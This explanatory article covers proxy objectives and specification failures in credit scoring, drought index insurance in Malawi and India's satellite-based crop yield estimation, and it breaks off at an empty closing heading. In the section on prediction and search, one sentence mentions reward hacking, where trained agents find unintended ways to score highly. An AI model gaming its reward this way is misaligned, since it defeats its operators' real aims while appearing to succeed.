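# Proxy objectives and specification failures in agricultural, mining and credit-scoring AI

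## What is a proxy objective, and when is it to blame for a failure?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of something its operator wants but cannot measure directly. For example, an insurer that cannot weigh every harvest estimates crop yields from satellite images, a mine counts the tonnes its trucks move, and a lender forecasts whether an applicant will repay. The target can be wrong both in systems that use machine learning, in which software fits a statistical model to past records, and in systems that apply fixed rules people wrote.

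The operator's aim is what the organisation running a system wants it to achieve. A specification failure occurs when the system does what its builders told it to do but the result defeats that aim, because the instruction was wrong or incomplete. In hindsight, almost any bad outcome looks like the result of a badly chosen target, even one caused by too little data, a broken sensor or a drought. Telling specification failures apart from these other failures requires following the aim through the steps that turn it into an action.

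### From aim to action

Suppose a market trader asks an online lender for a six-month loan of $400. The lender wants customers who will be profitable for years, but nobody can measure that on the day she applies, so the lender uses repayment of the loan as a proxy. This proxy already leaves out part of the aim, such as whether she comes back for a second loan and the cost of collecting the first.

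Before a model can use "repayment", someone has to turn it into a label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes the usual approach, in which a bank chooses borrowers by predicting the probability of a missed payment. Someone also has to choose how much arrears makes a loan bad. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed lending data in which a loan counted as bad after at least three consecutive months of arrears. Under that definition, a trader who misses two payments and catches up gets the same label as one who always pays on time. If the same flawed process labelled both the training records and the test records, the test score measures how well the model predicts the label and doesn't reveal errors in the label itself.

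Institutions also tend to use whatever data they already have on file as labels. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of American health programmes that used future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. They attribute this less to naivety than to hospitals keeping records for billing.

The trained model then estimates the trader's risk of default at, say, 12%. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish three reasons why such an estimate can be wrong even when the target is right. The model's form may be too simple for the pattern, the sample may be too small or unrepresentative, and the training procedure may stop short of the best fit.

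A decision rule then turns the estimate into a yes or a no, usually by approving applicants whose estimated risk is below some threshold. If a default costs the lender $300 and a repaid loan earns it $50, the break-even risk is 50/350, or about 14%, so the trader is approved. A lender that used a threshold set for a product with higher margins would make bad decisions even if its forecasts were perfect. The rule can also rank people by the wrong quantity. Suppose a lender has enough staff to phone a hundred borrowers before their due dates. It could call those with the highest risk or those whose risk a call would lower the most, and these may be different people. Liu and colleagues write the first rule as a threshold on the expected outcome without the intervention, E[Y(0) | X], and the second as a threshold on the expected change, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where X is what the operator knows about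 the person. The second rule requires evidence about how calls affect repayment, which a record of past repayments does not contain.

The last link is the action. The lender sets an amount, an interest rate and a due date, and an employee may overrule the software. People may also ignore recommendations. In one pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested employment programmes.

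Real projects rarely go through these steps in a single pass. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a firm they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist for its parent company during the fieldwork. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team decided that a good lead was one a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. It was commonly believed in the market that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, so the team defined quality as a score above 500. The models did little better than chance for people near that line, and the company halted the project. The team had a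 sensible reason for each substitution. Yet by the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling low scores apart, whereas the team had set out to find people whom dealers would finance. CarCorp never used the model and it harmed nobody, so the case shows how targets drift but not that the drift causes harm.

### Selective labels

The lender's decision also limits what it can learn afterwards. If it turns the trader away, nobody learns whether she would have repaid, and her record has no label. Outcomes missing because of the decision itself are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant returns only if a judge released the defendant. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from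 the system it would replace or improve.

Credit scoring allows an unusually direct measurement of the problem. Monedo, a company that made small loans to customers in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, against 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved normally. Selection cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data would have defaulted, the bad rate for accepted and rejected applicants combined would have been about 58%, so the random sample must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in its date or mix of customers. A simulation in the same paper isolates the effect better, because the researchers knew every simulated applicant's true outcome. A test on previously accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of newly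 approved loans would go bad, but about 21% did.

Selective labels are a fault in the evidence and can occur even when the target is good. They can hide either a bad model or a bad target. Fixing this requires ground truth, which is a direct measurement of the outcome for everyone or for a random sample. Ground truth is expensive to collect. Monedo's sample, for example, contained about 1,300 bad loans.

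### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The best-known account of why proxies fail comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, each of which calls for a different remedy.

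In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. A seed company grows hundreds of wheat varieties on one small plot each and picks the variety with the highest yield. That variety is probably good, but it probably also had good soil. Write M for the measured yield, G for the variety's true quality and e for the luck of the plot, all as distances from the average, so that

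M = G + e.

Suppose G and e are independent and normally distributed, centred on zero, with equal variance. A variety scores M = 10. Since G and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, their expected values given M must be equal, and they must add up to 10. Each is therefore 5: the variety that measured 10 above average is expected to be only 5 above average in truth. For unequal variances the rule is

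E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

If the company tests each variety on three independent plots and takes the mean, the variance of e falls to a third and the expected quality of a variety scoring 10 rises to 7.5. The top scorer is the best choice in either case. The mistake is promising farmers the full 10, so regressional Goodhart alone is a weak reason to call a target wrong.

The extremal variant is worse because maximising the proxy leads to a bad choice. For example, an adviser might study fields that received up to 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, where each extra kilogram raised the yield. Software that maximises the yield predicted by a line fitted to this data recommends 300 kilograms, and the crop grows tall, falls over and rots. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The fitted line may have been too simple all along, missing a curve too slight to notice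 in the observed range, or the real relationship may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so the goal does not improve. Suppose a lender notices that applicants with savings accounts repay more often, so it opens an account for every borrower. Repayment rates do not change, because steady income had led the earlier applicants both to save and to repay.

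In the adversarial variant, other people change their behavior in response to the measure. For example, if a mine pays its haulage contractors by the load, drivers may start tipping half-empty trucks. Borrowers who learn what raises a credit score can similarly game it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that involves a reward a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people collected by breeding cobras.

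*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes this division, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case does not resemble what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection is reasonable, because nothing collapses in the wheat trial and a statistician would call the effect regression to the mean. The four names are still useful for diagnosis because different failures need different fixes, and more plots would help the seed company but not the mine.

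The damage done by hard selection depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the critical feature is the tail of this distribution, meaning how common very large gaps between goal and measure are. With long tails, the highest scores can be mostly error, and pushing the measure further becomes useless or harmful for the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter, even though its correlation with the score among the selected cases shrinks towards zero. They also construct an example with heavy-tailed errors in which the goal falls towards its minimum. Few operators know which situation they are in, since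 that would require ground truth on the rare cases with extreme scores.

### Prediction and search

A model that only predicts scores the trader's application as submitted, while a system that searches compares many possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. It might compare thousands of combinations of loan size, interest rate and due date and offer her the one with the highest predicted profit. That could be a $2,000 loan on terms no previous borrower had, so the model would have no records to base its prediction on.

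The wheat trial shows why the number of options matters. With ten varieties, the best measured yield is on average about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, while the true yield of that variety is about 1.1 above. With a thousand varieties, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Testing a hundred times as many varieties finds a better one, but it also roughly doubles the gap between measured and true yield. If the errors are extremal, the larger search may not find a better variety at all.

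Proxy failures can also affect models that only make predictions. A lender that ranks applicants and accepts the top tenth is selecting on the score, even though the model only forecasts. Manheim and Garrabrant start from this set-up. The pressure on the proxy is weaker here than in a system that designs its own options. It is stronger still in agents trained by trial and error to maximise a reward, some of which find unintended ways to score highly, which is called reward hacking.

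### Telling a wrong target from other failures

Three questions do most of the work in judging a particular case.

Whether a proxy objective is to blame for a failure depends partly on whether the system did what its builders specified. If a lender's software misreads a currency field or a truck's sensor fails, the specification may have been fine, and the fix is to repair the software or the sensor.

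A result is a specification failure only if it conflicts with the operator's own aim. If the trader repays by skipping meals and the lender makes its profit, she is harmed but the lender has got what it wanted. That is a conflict of interest, not a specification failure, though it may be a reason to regulate the lender. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the operator wanted, which is often the weakest part of the evidence. Passi and Barocas found that goals shifted during the project they studied, and organisations commonly pursue several at once. Contracts, tender documents and staff targets from before the event are better evidence than an aim the company announces after a scandal, which proves little.

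One way to tell whether a proxy objective is to blame for a harm is to ask whether the harm would remain if the model were replaced by a perfect forecaster of the same target, one that knows every applicant's label in advance. If it would remain, the target or the decision rule is suspect. Otherwise, the cause was prediction error. Liu and colleagues cite a clear example of prediction error from medicine, where a widely used hospital warning system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Nobody disputes that finding sepsis early is a good target.

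Applied to the trader, the main kinds of failure look like this:

| Kind of failure | What happens to the $400 loan | Would a better forecast of the same label have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | The lender wants a lasting customer. The model correctly forecasts repayment, and she repays by selling her stock and closing her business. | No |
| Prediction error | The model puts her risk at 12%, when one in five people like her default. | Yes |
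| Changed conditions | The city shuts the market a month after she borrows. | Only if the forecast could have foreseen the closure |
| Mechanical or software fault | A currency error multiplies her recorded income by a hundred. | No, the software needs repair |
| Misuse | A manager uses her repayment score to decide whether to hire her. | No, hiring is outside the score's purpose |

Changed conditions count as an outside cause when a city closes a market, but sometimes the system itself causes the change. Maier and colleagues describe this feedback, known as performativity, in which a model alters the population that it then has to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that in medicine a model can predict well and still do harm once doctors act on it. The same could happen in lending if the lender charges the trader a high rate because her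 score is poor, and the rate pushes her into default. A later accuracy check would count that forecast as a success.

A system may have both a wrong target and a weak model. Improving the model then doesn't always help, because predicting a bad label more accurately can move decisions further from the aim. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) disputes, on related grounds, the common advice to give a risk model all available data. A wrong target can also predate the software. A branch manager whose bonus depends on low arrears will turn away much the same customers as a model that predicts default, so it helps to check what the operator did before it automated.

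### How cases become public

Knowledge of these failures comes mainly from regulators, company statements, researchers and campaigners, and each source misses a good deal. Regulators tend to investigate events with a date and a victim. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle as a typical case that gets recorded. The paper lists six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public database: the harm is detectable, someone recognises it as a failure of AI, a record survives, the record reaches someone who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the report fits the database's definitions. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes is the paper's example of a harm that does not get through. No borrower can afford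 to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern.

Specification failures are probably especially unlikely to pass the second filter. When a truck hits a wall, the malfunction is obvious, but a model that predicts its label correctly appears to be working, and the people it rejects usually don't know what it was predicting.

Companies disclose little about their AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings are written for investors, so they include harm to a borrower or a farmer only when it threatens the company's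 finances. Lenders and insurers without a US registration do not appear in them. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) similarly describes company annual reports as a useful record of the risks that firms disclose but a poor record of actual incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, but nobody is required to publish them.

Researchers can learn more when a company gives them access, but their findings are then limited to companies willing to do so. Three of the Monedo study's five authors worked for Monedo at the time. Campaigners start from the people harmed and find cases that no operator would announce. But they can seldom inspect the model, and they may blame an algorithm for harm caused by a written policy.

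The main public databases draw mostly on press reports, so they also reflect the biases of news coverage. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the volunteer-run AI Incident Database favours surprising or controversial events and relies almost exclusively on reports in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla and Facebook among the companies with the most incidents in that database, at about 6% each. Failures in drought insurance in rural India or phone lending in Kenya may get less attention as a result.

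The number of known cases therefore does not show how often such failures happen. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how readily people report, how widely operators use the systems and how often each use does harm. A single well-documented case can still establish that a mechanism is real. Failures that hurt only the operator are the most likely to be missing. For example, a lender that lost good customers because of its model's target may have the records to discover this, but it has strong commercial reasons to keep them private.

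## What happens when a yield or drought model decides an insurance payout?

Index insurance pays farmers according to a number that stands in for their losses, such as rainfall estimated by satellite or the average yield of a village. This spares the insurer the expense of visiting every damaged field. Everyone covered by the index gets the same rate, and farmers can't raise their payouts by neglecting a crop because one field barely affects the index.

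The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the index shows no loss when the insured has suffered one, or the reverse. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an early example from Malawi. For four years the government held drought contracts tied to a national average. Despite several droughts, they never paid out, because whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average up.

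### From rainfall to a payout in Malawi

In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance for a premium of $4.7 million from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer affiliated with an agency of the African Union. The government planned to spend any payout on food and cash for people whose harvests had failed. Africa RiskView, a model that uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, determined whether ARC owed anything.

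Africa RiskView models the growing season in ten-day steps, starting when one step brings 20 mm of rain. In each step it assumes that the soil absorbs 95% of the satellite's rainfall estimate, and compares that amount with the water maize needs at that stage. Up to 50 mm of surplus carries over to the next step. Suppose the crop needs 40 mm in each of three steps, and the rainfall is 70, 10 and 0 mm. The soil absorbs 66.5 mm in the first step, which covers the need and leaves 26.5 mm. In the second step this surplus and 9.5 mm of new water supply 36 mm, leaving nothing for the third. The crop has received 76 of the 120 mm it needed, or 63%. The same percentage for a whole season is called the water requirements satisfaction index.

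The model then compares each district's index with a benchmark, which in Malawi's policy was the median of the previous five seasons. Where the index is below the benchmark, the model uses fixed data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate how many people the shortfall affects, and converts that number into the cost of helping them. Malawi's policy paid only if this modelled cost exceeded $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million people. From ARC's figures, Reeves calculates that the policy covered about 27% of the excess:

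payout ≈ 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million), up to a maximum of $30 million.

### The wrong maize

Malawi's 2015/16 season was disastrous. The president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May a national committee working with UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, would need food aid. Africa RiskView put the number affected by the drought at 20,594, according to Reeves, so no payout was due. It also placed them in two central districts, whereas field surveys found that the south was worst hit.

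After investigating the discrepancy, African Risk Capacity (2016) reported in a November statement that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges and that the model had "performed as expected" given its settings. The fault was in the setting for how long maize takes to mature. ARC and the government had agreed on 120 to 140 days, but household surveys conducted with researchers from a Malawian university showed that many farmers had switched to varieties that take 90 days. Reeves puts the share of 90-day maize at 60%.

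The same dry spell can lower the index more for a short-season crop than for a long-season one. As a simplified example, suppose a crop needs the same amount of water in every ten-day step, and a dry spell leaves it with none for three steps and enough in all the others. A 130-day crop gets enough water in 10 of 13 steps, for an index of 77%, while a 90-day crop gets enough in 6 of 9, for an index of 67%. Longer-growing maize also has more time to benefit from late rain. ARC found that year's rainfall pattern particularly bad for short-season varieties, though they can do well in other droughts.

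Correcting the crop in the model raised its count to about 2 million people. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million, which Malawi received in January 2017. The government had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 so it could start distributing food by August.

The maize setting alone may not explain the missing payout. Reeves reports that ARC had tried the same correction earlier, and that it raised the count but not enough to trigger a payout. ARC later called the crop assumption decisive. Six months after the payout was announced, Reeves could find no detailed public analysis of how the count changed under different assumptions, so outsiders could not check which account was right.

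Other settings also lowered the count. Most of the previous five seasons had been drier than the long-run average, so the benchmark was low and a dry season looked normal in all but two districts. The model left out the effect of high temperatures on the crop's water needs and gave no extra weight to dry spells at the stages when maize is most easily damaged. In a private presentation that Reeves quotes, ARC described a "perfect storm" in which errors that usually cancel out all went in the same direction. The presentation also suggested that the maize mistake arose because the modellers had concentrated on matching the results of past droughts, when farmers grew different maize.

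### Who counted as affected?

ARC described the corrected result as a reasonable picture of conditions on the ground, but 2 million is still less than a third of 6.5 million. Much of the remaining gap exists because the model was designed to count only people affected by unusually low rainfall in that one season. It did not account for maize prices, which had risen to more than 60% above their three-year average for the time of year, so that people who bought their food went hungry even if they grew none. It also did not account for flood and drought damage to the previous harvest, which had left many families with little to fall back on.

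The same narrow target led the index to rate the 2014/15 season as worse than the next one, even after the correction. According to ARC, the policy would have paid $15.6 million for 2014/15 if Malawi had held it then. But about 2.8 million people needed food aid after that harvest, compared with 6.7 million, by a later estimate, after the next one.

The payout formula can be used to separate the effects of the maize error, the narrow target and the contract. Correcting the maize error raised the payout from nothing to $8.1 million. If the model had counted all 6.5 million people at the contract's implied cost of about $42 each, the modelled cost would have been about $274 million and the payout would have reached its $30 million limit. The government and its partners put the full cost of the response at $395 million. Even with a perfect count, Malawi and its donors would have had to pay more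 than 90% of that, because the contract was never meant to cover it.

A perfect count of the people affected by that season's rainfall would probably have triggered a payout, so the initial refusal was mainly an estimation error. The error was unusual because the software ran exactly as specified, but the specification described a crop that many farmers had stopped growing. Hunger caused by prices and the previous year's losses is a clearer case of a wrong target, since even a perfect measurement of that season's drought would miss it.

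ActionAid and ARC draw different lessons from the policy. Reeves calls it an experiment that failed Malawi, and criticises the model as a black box that even the officials dealing with ARC struggled to understand. The policy had no fund for cases in which the index missed a real crisis and no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision. ARC had told Reeves that it did not expect basis risk to be a problem at the national level. Reeves also argues that insurance is a poor way to pay for droughts expected every five years, citing a cost-benefit study by Clarke and Hill that ARC had requested. According to VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi*, ARC rejected the ActionAid report's findings and replied that it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model. In its 2016 statement, ARC called the software robust and blamed the input data.

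Both organisations have an interest in the dispute. ActionAid campaigns for cooperatives and social protection instead of insurance, while ARC needs governments to keep buying its policies. But they agree on the maize, and much of the technical criticism in Reeves's report comes from ARC's own presentation. They still disagree, partly about whether the crop setting counts as part of the model. This distinction made no difference to Malawi, the policyholder, because it had bought the equations and the settings together. The officials and other experts Reeves interviewed would not have renewed the policy, and the government did not renew it.

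A way to review payouts would have helped, but it would also have made index insurance slower and less predictable by letting people argue about the loss afterwards. The German government, one of ARC's main backers, opposed any precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. Some Malawian sources told Reeves that something close to bargaining had taken place, while ARC insisted that it had only corrected the reference crop.

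### India's claim formula and its harvest records

India's main crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), uses yield rather than rainfall as its index. For widespread losses, it compares the average yield of an insurance unit, usually a village or village council area, with a benchmark called the threshold yield. Farmers pay a premium of at most 2% of the insured sum for monsoon-season (*kharif*) crops and 1.5% for winter-season (*rabi*) grains and oilseeds. The central and state governments pay the rest.

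Officials have traditionally measured yield with crop-cutting experiments. They choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, harvest it and weigh the crop. They usually run 8 to 24 experiments per crop in each unit, and more than a million a year across India, according to *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026), a study for the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) in Delhi. The method measures grain directly, but it is slow and depends on local officials who know the farmers.

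The claim per hectare is

claim = ((TY − AY) / TY) × sum insured,

where AY is the unit's actual yield this season and TY is the threshold yield. To find the threshold, officials average the best five of the last seven years' yields and multiply by an indemnity level that the state sets. If AY is above TY, the claim is zero.

Mahaur and Khurana give an invented example of two villages that both harvest 750 kg of soybean per hectare in 2025, with a sum insured of Rs 42,000 per hectare and an indemnity level of 90%. In the first village, the best five recorded yields average 1,110 kg, so the threshold is 999 kg and the claim is (249/999) × 42,000, or about Rs 10,468. In the second, the best five average 847 kg, so the threshold is 762.3 kg and the claim is about Rs 677.

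The state of Madhya Pradesh, however, uses an indemnity level of 80%, according to Punjab Kesari's *MP Cabinet approves Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana for next five years* (2026). At that level, the second village would get nothing:

| Recorded history | Mean of best five years | Claim at 90% indemnity | Claim at 80% indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher recorded yields | 1,110 kg/ha | about Rs 10,468 per ha | about Rs 6,527 per ha |
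| Lower recorded yields | 847 kg/ha | about Rs 677 per ha | nothing |

If the lower records are accurate, the second village has had an ordinary year for its land and a small claim is reasonable. But if officials understated past harvests, the village has lost as much grain as the first one and gets almost no compensation.

District officials told Mahaur and Khurana that reported yields were often lower than the real ones so that farmers could claim more, and that insurers sometimes paid for losses that had not occurred. Small farmers said large landowners used their friendships with local officials and politicians to get generous claims. The officials also said some farmers overstated their yields to collect more from a state programme that compensates them when market prices are low. This misreporting is adversarial Goodhart, and whether yields were understated or overstated depended on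 which programme paid more.

A falsely low yield figure raises the claim in the year it is entered, but it then stays in the seven-year window and can lower later thresholds, which reduces later claims. The average excludes the two worst years, so an occasional false entry has a limited effect. Distorting a threshold as much as the second village's would require understated yields in most years.

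### Satellites take over in Madhya Pradesh

In July 2023 India's agriculture ministry introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH), which estimates yields from satellite images, weather data and models. States had to give these estimates a weight of at least 30%, with crop-cutting experiments making up the rest. Five states chose 30%, and Haryana, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh chose 40%. Madhya Pradesh, which had run its own pilot in 2022, chose 100% from the start.

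The weight given to the YES-TECH estimate can determine whether farmers receive anything. Suppose crop cutting finds 600 kg per hectare in a village, YES-TECH estimates 900 kg, and the threshold is 888 kg. With a 40% weight, the official yield is 720 kg and farmers receive about 19% of the sum insured. With a 100% weight, the official yield is 900 kg and they receive nothing. Payouts in Madhya Pradesh therefore depend much more on the model's accuracy than payouts in neighbouring states do.

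The ministry allows five kinds of model. Madhya Pradesh uses machine learning for its monsoon crops, including soybean and rice. The model learns how past yields varied with satellite measurements, weather and soil, then applies those patterns to the current season. Those past yields come from crop-cutting experiments, including any whose results officials falsified.

For winter wheat, the state uses a semi-physical model. It estimates how much sunlight the crop absorbs, partly from how green it looks in satellite images, and how efficiently the plants turn that light into growth. It then converts the total plant matter into yield using a fixed factor for each crop. The model doesn't need past yields, so false records cannot distort its estimates, but they still distort the threshold that officials compare those estimates with.

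In both seasons, field workers check conditions at marked points. The state had 130,989 of these points in August 2025, about 41% of them for soybean. The scheme's term for these checks is "ground truthing", but the workers record things like crop height, foliage and soil moisture and don't weigh the harvest, so the visits don't measure yield. District officials added that the visits were sometimes a formality, carried out to meet the scheme's targets, and in those cases the number of visits completed had become a proxy for knowing the state of the crop.

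### Why did payouts fall?

Farmers in several districts of Madhya Pradesh protested in 2024–25 that their payouts were too low. Down To Earth (2026), a magazine linked to CSE, reports that monsoon-season claims in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha districts fell by about 75%, from Rs 2.18 billion in 2018 to Rs 552 million in 2024. Winter-season claims fell by about 92%, to Rs 93 million.

These figures are weak evidence against the satellites because the comparison begins five years before YES-TECH, at a high point for claims. Factly reports that claims across India peaked at Rs 294 billion in 2018–19 and had fallen to Rs 155 billion by 2023–24, when most states still relied mainly or entirely on crop cutting. Comparing yearly figures for the three districts with those for similar districts elsewhere would give much better evidence of the change's effect.

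Mahaur and Khurana chose the three districts because farmers there had demanded an end to satellite-based claims, and went there to find out why the farmers were unhappy. They spoke to about 50 farmers in 13 villages, and to local officials, insurers, the state agriculture department and the state science council that runs the system. Their study is a good record of what each group believed, but they did not measure any yields.

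They conclude that the main cause was past under-reporting. False records had led to unjustifiably large claims under the old system and had also lowered the thresholds used under the new one. The arithmetic is sound, and the small farmers' accounts support the conclusion. These farmers had little reason to defend the old system, since some of them had received nothing under it either. Down To Earth reported that, at a panel in May 2026, an executive from the insurer HDFC Ergo pointed out that recorded production and claims for crop losses had both been high when YES-TECH was introduced, which is hard to explain if both were honestly reported.

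Much of the other support comes from organisations with a stake in the result. Insurers gain when claims fall. The state may gain too, because both cost-sharing arrangements it is considering return part of the surplus to governments when claims are low. The science council would be defending its own estimates. The explanation may still be right, but agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than it looks. The study's example uses invented numbers, so it shows how under-reporting could lower a claim, but not how much it did in Sehore. A better test would compare old village records with independent evidence, such as how much grain local markets bought.

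Officials at the state agriculture department also said that the models inherit errors from the old crop-cutting data used to train them. This is true of the machine-learning model, but it does not straightforwardly explain low payouts. If officials had understated every yield by a fifth, and the model had learned to do the same, both TY and AY would be a fifth too low, so the fraction (TY − AY)/TY and the claim would not change. Claims fall when the new estimates understate yields less than the old records do. The effect of uneven errors is harder to predict. If officials mostly understated good harvests, for example, the model would underestimate the difference between good and bad years.

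State officials also said that recent seasons had been mild, which farmers disputed. Later payouts suggest that the season matters a great deal. Across Madhya Pradesh, claims were Rs 9.6 billion in 2023–24 and Rs 2.8 billion in 2024–25. In July 2026, the state paid Rs 14.6 billion for the 2025 monsoon season alone, according to Prokerala's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026). About 1.05 million farmers received money, or roughly two in five of those insured. Any faults in YES-TECH and the thresholds did not prevent large payouts after a bad season, but a statewide total does not show whether the right villages received them.

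The farmers' explanation was that satellites cannot detect whether soybean pods contain beans. A farmer in Bhopal district described crops that looked lush at harvest but had empty pods, and a government extension officer there confirmed several such cases. Officials also said some farmers sowed at nearly twice the recommended density, which makes a field's condition harder to judge from above. Green leaves are a reasonable proxy for grain in wheat and rice, where growth above ground tends to track yield, but a worse one for soybean when something prevents the beans from filling. The model therefore probably overestimates yield in the villages where farmers most need a payout.

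The state department replied that the empty pods probably resulted from seed varieties or farming methods, not from a fault in the technology. In doing so, it confused the cause of a loss with its measurement. A model that estimates a good harvest where there were no beans is wrong, whatever emptied the pods. The cause could matter for coverage, since the scheme excludes preventable losses, but the claim formula uses only the yield. It remains unclear how often the model makes this mistake and how much it costs farmers.

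The empty pods and the distorted thresholds need different remedies. The empty pods are a prediction error, because a perfect measurement of yield would solve the problem. The second village in the example would still receive Rs 677 or nothing even if the system measured 750 kg exactly, because its compensation depends on a false history. If the under-reporting was as common as officials say, the threshold rule is a specification failure that satellites cannot fix.

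Some complaints may reflect basis risk that predates the satellites. Makhan Singh Mewada, a farmer in Sehore, told Down To Earth that rain and animals had destroyed more than a third of his soybean in 2025 and that he had received nothing a year after filing his claim. If his neighbours had good harvests, the village's average yield could have stayed above the threshold even if measured perfectly. District officials described two farmers with adjacent fields of the same size and similar losses who received Rs 40,000 and Rs 60,000. The area formula should pay neighbours in the same unit at the same rate for the same crop. The difference could come from a unit boundary, a different insured sum or a mistake, and the study does not establish which.

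Many wheat and rice farmers were satisfied with YES-TECH, mainly because claims that used to take years now arrived on time. Rice farmers in Jabalpur district received claims after several years without any. Mahaur and Khurana recommend that other states gradually move to a 100% weight, though they acknowledge that payouts in the three districts may not match farmers' losses.

### How accurate is YES-TECH?

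Remote-sensing teams at the insurance companies told Mahaur and Khurana that there was room for an error of 20 to 30%, which is large compared with the losses the system has to detect. In the first village of the example, with an 80% indemnity level, the threshold is 888 kg and the true yield of 750 kg entitles farmers to Rs 6,527 per hectare. They would receive nothing if the estimate were 20% too high, at 900 kg, and about Rs 13,600 if it were 20% too low, at 600 kg. The errors would largely average out over many villages, so the insurer's total bill would be fairly accurate, but each farmer's payout would still depend on the estimate for a single village.

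Comparing the system with crop cutting is less informative than it seems. *Yield Estimation using Technology (YES-TECH)*, a page from ICRISAT, an agricultural research institute that promotes the system, cites the match between satellite forecasts and crop-cutting results in pilots as evidence of reliability. But if officials manipulated the crop-cutting results, a close match could mean that the model had reproduced the manipulation. A poor match is just as ambiguous, because either method could be wrong. At the May panel, Vinaykumar Awate, an agriculture official from Maharashtra, described very large differences between the two methods in some districts and called for independent analysis. To find out which method is wrong, someone with no stake in the claims would have to harvest and weigh randomly chosen plots.

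Fewer official disputes do not show that yield estimates are accurate. The Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, was told in a written answer that technology had significantly reduced yield disputes between states and insurers (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Farmers are not a party to those disputes, and a state and an insurer can agree on an estimate that is wrong for a village.

The governments have nevertheless continued to expand the system. In May 2026 Madhya Pradesh's cabinet extended the insurance scheme for five years and kept the 80% indemnity level. The announcement praised satellite assessment but did not mention replacing the threshold with an "ideal" yield, a temporary fix that insurers and the CSE study had both suggested. Odisha Diary's *Shivraj Singh Chouhan Reviews Summer Moong Procurement and Crop Insurance Implementation* (2026) reports that the federal agriculture minister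 discussed the scheme's implementation with ministers from the state in late August. The Press Information Bureau's fact sheet *प्रधानमंत्री फसल बीमा योजना* (2026), issued the next day, reports that some states have raised the weight of YES-TECH to 50%.

State officials and insurers expect the remaining problems to shrink as technology-based estimates replace the old records. This is plausible for the threshold, but it will be slow because the window covers seven years, so records from before 2023 will continue to affect claims until about 2030. The state department also expects retraining the models on their own past estimates to improve accuracy, but this is riskier. If a model mistook empty pods for a good harvest, the error would enter the record and later be used to train the model. Crop cutting could reveal the error, but the federal government plans to phase it out as YES-TECH spreads,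 according to Organiser's *Cabinet approves continuation of PM Fasal Bima Yojana, restructured weather-based crop insurance* (2025).

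## Can a farm model predict well and still advise badly?

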